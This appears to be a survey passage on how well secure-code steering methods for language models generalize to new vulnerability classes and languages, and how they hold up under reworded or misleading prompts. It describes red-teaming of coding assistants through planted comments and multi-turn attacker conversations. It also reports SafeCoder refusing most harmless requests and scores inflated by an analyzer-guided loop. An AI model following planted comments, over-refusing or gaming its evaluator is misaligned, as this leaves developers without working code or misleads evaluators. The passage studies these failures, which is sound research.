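A held-out class can have a new number and still involve a familiar mistake. MITRE arranges its weaknesses in a hierarchy. SQL injection, command injection and XPath injection (CWE-643) all fall under CWE-74, the general failure to neutralize special characters in text that a program passes to another component. XPath is a language for searching XML documents. In these invented lines, the mistake and the repair are nearly the same for both query languages:

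```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # CWE-89
tree.xpath("//user[name = '" + name + "']")                    # CWE-643

db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))      # repaired
tree.xpath("//user[name = $n]", n=name)                        # repaired
```

A model that has learned to avoid one kind of injection has already seen most of what it needs to avoid another. Buffer errors overlap in the same way. Reading past the end of an array (CWE-125) and writing past it (CWE-787) are both subtypes of CWE-119, and a bounds check prevents either. Storing a password in the source code (CWE-798), however, has little in common with injection or buffer errors.

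Held-out vulnerability classes are held out only from the steering data. The base model's original training data probably covered most of them. A gain on a held-out class can therefore mean that the method taught the model a general principle, or only that it drew on what the model had already learned.

### SafeCoder's negative result

In 2024, He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with ordinary tuning on 15 short Python scenarios from ten vulnerability classes missing from SafeCoder's training data, including code injection, hard-coded passwords and error messages that reveal internal details. The last column gives SafeCoder's gain over ordinary tuning on the 60 main scenarios, whose classes were in the training data.

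| Model | Held-out secure rate, ordinary tuning | Held-out secure rate, SafeCoder | Change, held-out classes | Change, trained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 | +21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 | +26.5 |

SafeCoder's average gain was about 25 points on vulnerability classes included in training and less than 2 on held-out classes, where only Mistral clearly improved. He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder does not generalize strongly across classes.

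The failure is more surprising because three of the ten classes (code injection, log injection and XPath injection) are closely related to SQL and command injection, which SafeCoder was trained to avoid. But each of the three had only one scenario, so a gain on them might not show in the averages.

The ablation in the same paper also supports this. When He and colleagues trained only on SVEN's pairs, the model did poorly on the classes that their new data would have added. SafeCoder's broad coverage thus came from having examples of each class. This fits how its losses work, since they raise or lower the probability of particular tokens in particular contexts. For example, making `2048` more likely in a call that creates an RSA key teaches a model little about where to store a password.

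### DeepGuard's four held-out classes

*DeepGuard* also trained on SVEN's nine classes, then tested 12 scenarios from four others: improper input validation (CWE-20), buffer overflow (CWE-119), deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) and incorrect file permissions (CWE-732). It reports that its secure share of working programs stayed high on all five models, while SVEN's dropped further on some, such as DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

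The three buffer overflow scenarios closely resemble scenarios for trained classes. In two of them, the model must return the array element at a user-supplied index. The scenarios for CWE-125, a trained class, differ only in specifying a result of −1 when the index is out of range. In the third, the model must copy text into a buffer, which is much like a scenario for the trained class CWE-787. The deserialization and file permission scenarios are further from the training data, so their results would be a better measure of transfer than the average over all 12 scenarios.

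The secure share also doesn't show whether DeepGuard solved fewer of the held-out tasks than the base model, which matters because DeepGuard lowered HumanEval scores on some models.

### Retrieval when the exact class is missing

Of the 94 CodeGuard+ tasks on which Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE, their retrieval method, 52 belong to a class in its database and 42 do not. The missing classes number 15 for Python and seven for C and C++. These are the joint rates without and with RESCUE:

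| Model | Classes in the database | Change | Classes not in the database | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2% → 78.1% | +9.9 | 49.3% → 50.2% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 76.8% | +20.2 | 44.5% → 49.9% | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.6% → 73.3% | +8.7 | 52.8% → 55.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.2% → 64.2% | −1.0 | 39.5% → 46.2% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% → 76.9% | +5.8 | 56.4% → 60.7% | +4.3 |

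The joint rate rose by an average of 3.9 points on the missing classes and 8.7 on the covered ones. All five models improved on the missing classes, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but 3.9 points on 42 tasks is fewer than two more tasks solved.

Shi and Zhang offer three explanations. Related classes, such as different kinds of buffer error, share patterns. Many guidelines are general enough to apply beyond their own class. The retrieved text may also activate knowledge that the model already has. If the third explanation is right, RESCUE works partly by reminding the model about security. A trial with a one-sentence security reminder on the same 42 tasks could test this.

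*SEEK* reports a joint rate of 85.2% on 13 classes for which its graph contains no directly linked fixes. This is higher than SEEK's best score on the whole benchmark, 77.4%, so the tasks for these classes seem to be easier than average, and the unaided model may also do well on them. Measuring how much SEEK added would require the unaided model's score on the same tasks.

Defining an unseen class as one with "no directly linked fixes" is loose. SEEK also searches a class's subtypes, so when a broad class has no fixes of its own, it can retrieve fixes from a narrower one. The planner model might also name a neighboring class that has fixes. When the search finds nothing relevant, any success on the task comes from the code model alone.

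### Training on injection, testing on memory errors

SecPI held out a whole family of weaknesses to avoid testing on close relatives of the training classes. Wang, Mündler and colleagues sorted the relevant CWEs by hand into 27 related to injection and 15 related to memory safety. They trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose classes all belonged to one family, then tested it on CWEval tasks from the other. XPath injection, for example, could not count as new for a model trained on SQL injection, because both belong to the injection family.

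The printed results contain an error. The table gives joint rates of 73.3% and 89.3% but secure shares of only 51.3% and 68.8%, and a joint rate can't exceed the secure share. The two rows of scores were probably swapped, while the gains printed beside them stayed in place. Read this way, the results are:

| Trained on | Tested on | Joint rate | Secure share of working programs | Implied pass@1 |
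|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% | 47.3% → 73.3% | 90% → 70% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 89.3% | 88% → 77% |

The last column supports this reading because it resembles the fall from about 84% to 71% that the same calculation gives for QwQ on the whole benchmark. If the gains had been swapped along with the scores, the untrained model would have solved only 39% of the memory tasks and 46% of the injection tasks, which does not fit its overall result. The paper's abstract gives the first joint gain as 9.9 points, but the table gives 8.9.

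Training on either class of problem substantially reduced the number of working but vulnerable programs on the other. Training on injection problems cut that number from about 47 to 19 per 100 attempts on memory tasks, and training on memory problems cut it from 44 to 8 on injection tasks. Some of the improvement came with a loss of correctness, and the number of broken programs on the memory tasks rose from about 10 to 30.

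The first test also covered a change of language, since all the training problems were in Python. Python manages memory automatically, and memory errors are mainly a problem in C and C++, so the memory-safety problems used for training can't have been mostly classic buffer overflows. The most common class in the memory-safety family was excessive memory allocation (CWE-789), and the family also includes infinite loops.

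The injection and memory families are not fully separate. The injection family includes improper input validation (CWE-20), and the memory family includes improper validation of an array index (CWE-129), so "check every input" applies to both. The researchers also filtered problems by label, but the teacher model's reasoning could cover any weakness. In the paper's example, that reasoning treats CWE-20 as relevant and rules out CWE-130, a mismatch between the stated and actual length of data. Training on injection problems may therefore have exposed a model to discussion of memory errors too.

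### SecureVibe's unseen classes

Wang, Peng and colleagues call a class unseen if its exact CWE number is absent from both of SecureVibe's training collections. SusVibes has 48 unseen classes across 78 tasks. Seven of these tasks also involve a trained class. With hint-based training, the joint rate on the 78 tasks rose from 7.7% to 19.2%.

Those percentages correspond to six tasks before training and 15 after it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). The number of working solutions rose by more, from 16 to 30, so the number of working but vulnerable solutions also rose, from 10 to 15. The trained agent was better at building unfamiliar features, and half of its working solutions were secure, compared with six of 16 before training.

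The gain on BaxBench is weaker evidence of transfer because the 140 tasks with unseen classes probably represent only ten applications, each built in 14 frameworks. The three unseen classes are log injection (CWE-117), resource exhaustion (CWE-400) and unrestricted file upload (CWE-434). Training with the graded reward raised the joint rate on these tasks from 10.7% (15 tasks) to 17.9% (25 tasks). Hint-based training added only four tasks.

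Every BaxBench task also tests exception handling, a class included in training, according to the researchers' breakdown of all 392 tasks. A solution must pass all of its security tests to count toward the joint rate, so an agent could raise its joint rate by handling exceptions better without improving its defense against the unseen weakness. Wang, Peng and colleagues also describe file upload as similar to path traversal, which was in the training data. The gain on these 140 tasks was 7.1 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points on the whole benchmark, as one would expect if these tasks were not very different from the rest.

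### From one programming language to others

A method can also meet a familiar weakness in an unfamiliar language. After SecPI's Python-only training, Wang, Mündler and colleagues measured the gains on CWEval's C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks separately:

| Model | Joint gain, languages other than Python | Joint gain, all languages | Gain in secure share, languages other than Python |
|---|---|---|---|
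| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +5.3 | +7.2 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +6.1 | +7.5 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +4.5 | +8.4 | +18.5 |

QwQ gained as much in the new languages as overall. The other three models gained less there than overall, so they must have improved more in Python, but most of the benefit carried over.

RESCUE's database contains only Python, C and C++ examples. When Shi and Zhang tested it on CWEval's Go and JavaScript tasks, the joint rate rose for all three models. Most of the gains were small. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 22.8% to 28.1% in Go and from 50.7% to 56.5% in JavaScript, and GPT-4o-mini gained 5.3 points in Go and 4.4 in JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3 rose more in Go, from 35.1% to 56.1%. The Go scores are all multiples of 1/57, which suggests 57 programs, so a gain of 5.3 points would be three programs and DeepSeek-V3's gain would be 12.

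SafeCoder was less consistent. Its RSA keys were always secure in Python but became less secure in Go, even though the training data included three Go examples of that weakness.

Lu and colleagues compared repair vectors and found that they depended more on the kind of misuse than on the language. This suggests that transfer between languages is easier than transfer between vulnerability classes.

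### Why training on reasoning transfers further

The following table lists the tests roughly by how far the held-out tasks were from the training data, nearest first. SafeCoder's figures are secure rates averaged over four models. The rest are joint rates, and RESCUE's are averaged over five models.

| Test | What was new | Gain on held-out classes | Gain for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureVibe on BaxBench | three classes, always alongside a trained one | +7.1 | +6.9 on the whole benchmark |
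| RESCUE on CodeGuard+ | classes missing from the database, some closely related | +3.9 | +8.7 on covered classes |
| SafeCoder | ten classes, three closely related | +1.6 | +25.3 on trained classes |
| SecureVibe on SusVibes | 48 classes | +11.5 | – |
| SecPI, memory safety to injection | a whole family of classes | +24.8 | +14.0 on all of CWEval, with full training |
| SecPI, injection to memory safety | a whole family, mostly in other languages | +8.9 | +14.0 on all of CWEval, with full training |

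SecPI gained more on the classes farthest from training than SafeCoder did on closer ones, which suggests that distance from training is not the main obstacle. Lenient scoring can't explain the difference, because SecPI's programs had to work as well as be secure, while SafeCoder's only had to be secure.

The choice of model is a more serious concern. SafeCoder's models had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and other models of the time gained little from a security reminder. QwQ 32B already had much more security knowledge, since SecPI's detailed security prompt alone raised its joint rate on CWEval nearly as much as full training did. Training mostly had to make QwQ look for risks routinely. Even training on problems judged irrelevant to security helped with this, so training on almost any family of weaknesses probably could too.

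Training on reasoning therefore probably does transfer better than training on security-critical tokens, because a habit of checking for risks helps with any class the model can recognize. But SecPI's test was easier than SafeCoder's in one respect, because its base model could already avoid many of the held-out weaknesses when told to look for them. Training QwQ on the injection family with SafeCoder's losses and testing it on the same memory tasks would separate the method's effect from the model's. A harder test of SecPI would use weaknesses that the base model fails to avoid even with the detailed security prompt.

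## Tests with reworded and misleading prompts

A request can also be unfamiliar because of its wording. Developers leave out details, ask casually or work in files full of old comments, and an attacker who can edit a project's files can add misleading comments. A prompt perturbation is a change to a request's wording or context that leaves the programming task the same. A steering method that depends on prompts phrased like its training data will do worse in everyday use than on its benchmark.

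In 2023, He and Vechev tested SVEN on variants of a single SQL injection scenario from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, with changes to the comments, the metadata or the surrounding code. The base model's secure rate fluctuated, while SVEN's stayed at 100%. They suggest that the trained prefix influences the model more strongly than small changes in the text do. But SQL injection was the largest class in SVEN's training data, so this was an easy case.

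### The Luxembourg audit, by the methods' own measures

In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published a broader audit of SVEN's trained prefix, SafeCoder's fine-tuning and PromSec's analyzer-guided prompts. Their perturbations included informal wording, fewer comments, reversed security advice (a comment that recommends the insecure choice) and irrelevant code. They first scored each method as its designers had, with CodeQL for SVEN and SafeCoder and with Bandit for PromSec. These are the secure rates:

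| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Informal wording | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| Fewer comments, phrased as a question | about 92% | 86.4% | – |
| Reversed advice | 80.6% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Irrelevant code | – | – | 91–98% |

Reversed advice hurt SVEN and SafeCoder most, lowering their scores by about 13 and 8 points, but four in five of their programs still passed CodeQL. The audit calls SafeCoder "highly susceptible" to such changes, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of under three points from informal wording. In a later position paper, Tessa and colleagues describe this loss as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness", which fits the numbers better.

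The models' following the comment's recommendation may explain only part of the drop under reversed advice. With SVEN's other prefix, which was trained to produce vulnerable code, reversed advice raised the secure rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model had simply followed the advice, the rate would have fallen. The unfamiliar comments seem to have weakened the influence of both prefixes.

### Why PromSec's rising score proves little

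PromSec's secure rate rose by 2 to 10 points under each of the nine perturbations tested. The largest gain came from adding 200 lines of unused functions, though there is no obvious reason why irrelevant code would make a program safer.

Tessa and colleagues' plausible explanation is that a more cluttered program triggers more rounds of revision, giving PromSec more chances to remove whatever Bandit flags. Since Bandit also produces the final score, that score can rise without the code becoming more secure.

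Chance may also have contributed, because PromSec ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers vary from run to run, and the researchers generated one program per prompt. All nine comparisons use the same baseline of 88%, so an unlucky baseline run would have made every perturbation look helpful.

### Whether the joint rates collapsed

The researchers then scored all three methods on an early, 180-task version of CodeSecEval, whose unit tests check both function and security. SVEN and SafeCoder generated up to ten programs for each of 67 code completion tasks. The audit also reports a "consensus" rate, which is meant to count only programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests. Every rate below is a share of the programs the method was supposed to generate, so a missing program counts as a failure.

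| Method and prompt | Programs written | Failed to run | Consensus rate | Passed the unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, unchanged | 79.4% | 46.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| SVEN, reversed advice | 63.0% | 38.4% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| SVEN, informal wording | 55.5% | 32.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder, unchanged | 73.4% | 37.0% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| SafeCoder, reversed advice | 77.8% | 41.2% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
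| SafeCoder, informal wording | 45.7% | 18.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| PromSec, unchanged | 100% | 60.0% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| PromSec, reversed advice | 100% | 70.8% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| PromSec, informal wording | 100% | 76.0% | 15.2% | 4.8% |

According to the abstract, the rates of programs that are both secure and functional "collapse to 3 to 17%" under adversarial conditions. That range comes from the consensus measure, by which the rates were already 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5% with unchanged prompts. Reversed advice changed them by at most 2.3 points, and two of the three rose. The big drop is between the 88% to 94% that the methods scored by their own measures and the 7% to 16% they scored by the consensus measure with unchanged prompts.

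Informal wording did cut the consensus rates of SVEN and SafeCoder by more than half, while PromSec's hardly changed. Much of the drop came from attempts that produced no program, which is a nuisance for a developer but not a security hole. SafeCoder produced a program in only 45.7% of attempts, down from 73.4%. Among the programs the models did write, the consensus share fell from about 14% to 9% for SafeCoder and from about 9% to 6% for SVEN.

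The unit test results better support the word "collapse". Under reversed advice, the number of programs that passed fell by more than three-quarters for both SVEN and PromSec, but barely changed for SafeCoder. PromSec's programs mainly lost functionality. The share that failed to run rose by almost 11 percentage points, while the share that ran but failed a test stayed at about 26%. These results are also the clearest evidence against treating PromSec's rising Bandit score as an improvement.

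### Problems with the joint figures

A program must pass the unit tests to count toward the consensus, so the consensus rate can't be higher than the unit-test pass rate. In the published results, it is higher in all nine cases. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rate is within 0.1 points of the share of programs that GPT-4o alone rated secure. The calculation apparently left out the unit tests. PromSec's 17.6% under reversed advice, the top of the headline range, is a poor measure of working code, since only 3.1% of those programs passed the tests.

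The unit-test figures are the better joint measure of security and correctness, but the tests have faults. One prompt specifies a function that reads a pickled login token, but the test supplies data in a different format, as in CodeSecEval's `getPickleData` task. In another case, PromSec generated a secure 2048-bit key despite a comment advising against strong encryption, but the program failed because it was a script without the function that the test calls. PromSec was at fault, but the error was unrelated to security.

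More seriously, the joint comparison includes no base models. The unsteered models might have lost just as much from the same prompt changes. If they would have lost more, then steering made the models more robust. Dai and colleagues did compare the steering methods with their base models, but only on unchanged prompts. SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo, all old models by 2026. The benchmark is also hard for newer models, as DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's low unguided score on another part of it showed.

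The audit gives no margins of error. It reports "zero variance" for SVEN and SafeCoder because a fixed random seed makes them produce the same programs each time, but a different seed could have given different rates. With 67 tasks, a change of two points is equivalent to a change in the programs for little more than one task.

### Accidental changes in wording

In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues distinguish unintentional changes, such as an ambiguous specification or casual phrasing, from attempts to get around a model's training. The two call for different tests. Testing how well a method works for ordinary users requires rewordings that are as innocent as the originals. The audit's informal prompts don't meet this requirement, because the researchers designed them to invite the vulnerability in question.

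Two studies of accidental wording come closer, though neither tested a steering method. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that poorly formed prompts were associated with less secure code. It then repeated the experiment with two sets of prompts that kept the meaning but changed the vocabulary, sentence structure or order of information. The overall trend stayed the same, though individual prompts could still have given different results after rewording.

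In *The Language of Security* (2026), Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues removed one phrase or clause at a time from 150 programming requests. Three open models then wrote 40,230 programs in C, Java and Python. The models wrote insecure code more often when the removed text was a condition, qualifier or other limit on what the program should do. Changes to the opening clause and removals late in the request were also associated with more vulnerabilities.

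Some of these removals probably changed the task as well as the wording. For example, cutting the last six words from "save the uploaded file if its name contains no slashes" removes a security requirement. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should worry less about style than about leaving out such conditions. A steered model might add the missing check on its own, which would be a benefit, but confirming this would require running the experiment on both steered and unsteered models.

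Adding a request for security to the prompt also has uneven effects. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study of five models in which such prompts changed the types of weakness but did not significantly reduce the total. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. Models that respond more readily to requests for security may also respond more readily to comments against it, so the newer reasoning-trained methods need their own tests.

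### Reasoning-trained models under deliberate pressure

PurpCode, the model trained on security rules and then by reinforcement learning, had such a test in a competition that *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes. Five university teams built safe coding assistants, and five others built automated attackers that held multi-turn conversations with the assistants. The organizers chose this format because most developers talk to an assistant over several turns, which the paper says single-prompt benchmarks fail to capture.

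Liu and colleagues took 1,000 of the conversations that attackers had aimed at a small version of PurpCode and replayed them to other models. The table shows the results for methods applied to the same 14-billion-parameter base model. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model answered appropriately, according to a model judge.

| Model | Secure rate, attack conversations | Harmless requests answered |
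|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.9% | 90.1% |
| ProSec | 58.0% | 94.3% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 26.3% |
| PurpCode, rule learning only | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| PurpCode, full training | 79.3% | 97.9% |

Unlike the Luxembourg audit, this comparison includes the base model, and PurpCode beat it by 31 points. The attackers had tailored their conversations to PurpCode, which should have made the test harder for PurpCode than for the other models. The gain carried over to longer conversations even though reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts.

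The secure rate doesn't show what PurpCode wrote. It comes from CodeGuru, the same analyzer that rewarded the model during training, and CodeGuru has nothing to flag in an answer without code. *SoK* warns that reinforcement learning can confuse refusing with coding securely. The rate can also be misleading for SafeCoder, which gained 20 points on the attack conversations but answered only about a quarter of the harmless requests. PurpCode answered nearly all of the harmless requests, but it may still have refused many of the attackers' requests, perhaps rightly. Liu and colleagues don't report a joint rate for these conversations, which would measure how often PurpCode wrote secure code that also worked.

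SecPI trains a model to think about security unprompted. Wang, Mündler and colleagues report no test of it with reworded or misleading prompts in their main results or stated limitations. SecPI's transfer to new vulnerability classes gives some reason for optimism, because a model that looks for risks itself should depend less on cues in the prompt. But SecPI's teacher model skipped its own analysis when the prompt named the CWEs, and a trained model might similarly rely on a false assurance in a comment.

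### When the user asks for the insecure option

A secure rate doesn't show whether the model should have followed reversed advice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks PurpCode for a program that sends email and says to leave out security measures. PurpCode begins its answer with a refusal. Its training reward encourages this to some extent, because a refusal earned more than insecure code. Secure code earned more than a refusal, so the reward also favors a better answer where one exists, such as an email program that uses an encrypted connection.

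The secure version often works just as well for the user. For example, a database query with placeholders returns the same rows, so a model can write it that way and mention the change. The choice is harder when the user needs the insecure behavior. A teacher may want a vulnerable program for a security class, or an engineer may have to connect to an old device that supports only outdated encryption. Neither a refusal nor a secure substitute helps them. But code tends to stay in use after the conversation ends, and its flaws usually harm the application's users, who never agreed to the risk. It seems reasonable for a model to comply and state the risk when the purpose is clear and the damage is contained, but to ask first if the code is meant for a public service.

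The source of an instruction also matters. In the audit's threat model, an outsider manipulates comments, documentation or bug reports. An agent that reads a repository will see text from many people, and an instruction to skip a check doesn't have the same authority in a comment as it does from the developer using the agent. None of the tests above varied the source of the advice while keeping its content the same.

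The login-token task is hard to score because even the unchanged prompt asks for pickle, the insecure option, which can run an attacker's code when it loads data. SafeCoder loaded the token with pickle both with and without the reversed advice, so the advice did not introduce that flaw. A single pass rate counts both programs as failures and doesn't show whether the model was following instructions or made a security mistake. Tessa and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, insecure programs and broken programs separately. When a prompt asks for insecure code, it would also help to count how often the model wrote a secure alternative and told the user about it.
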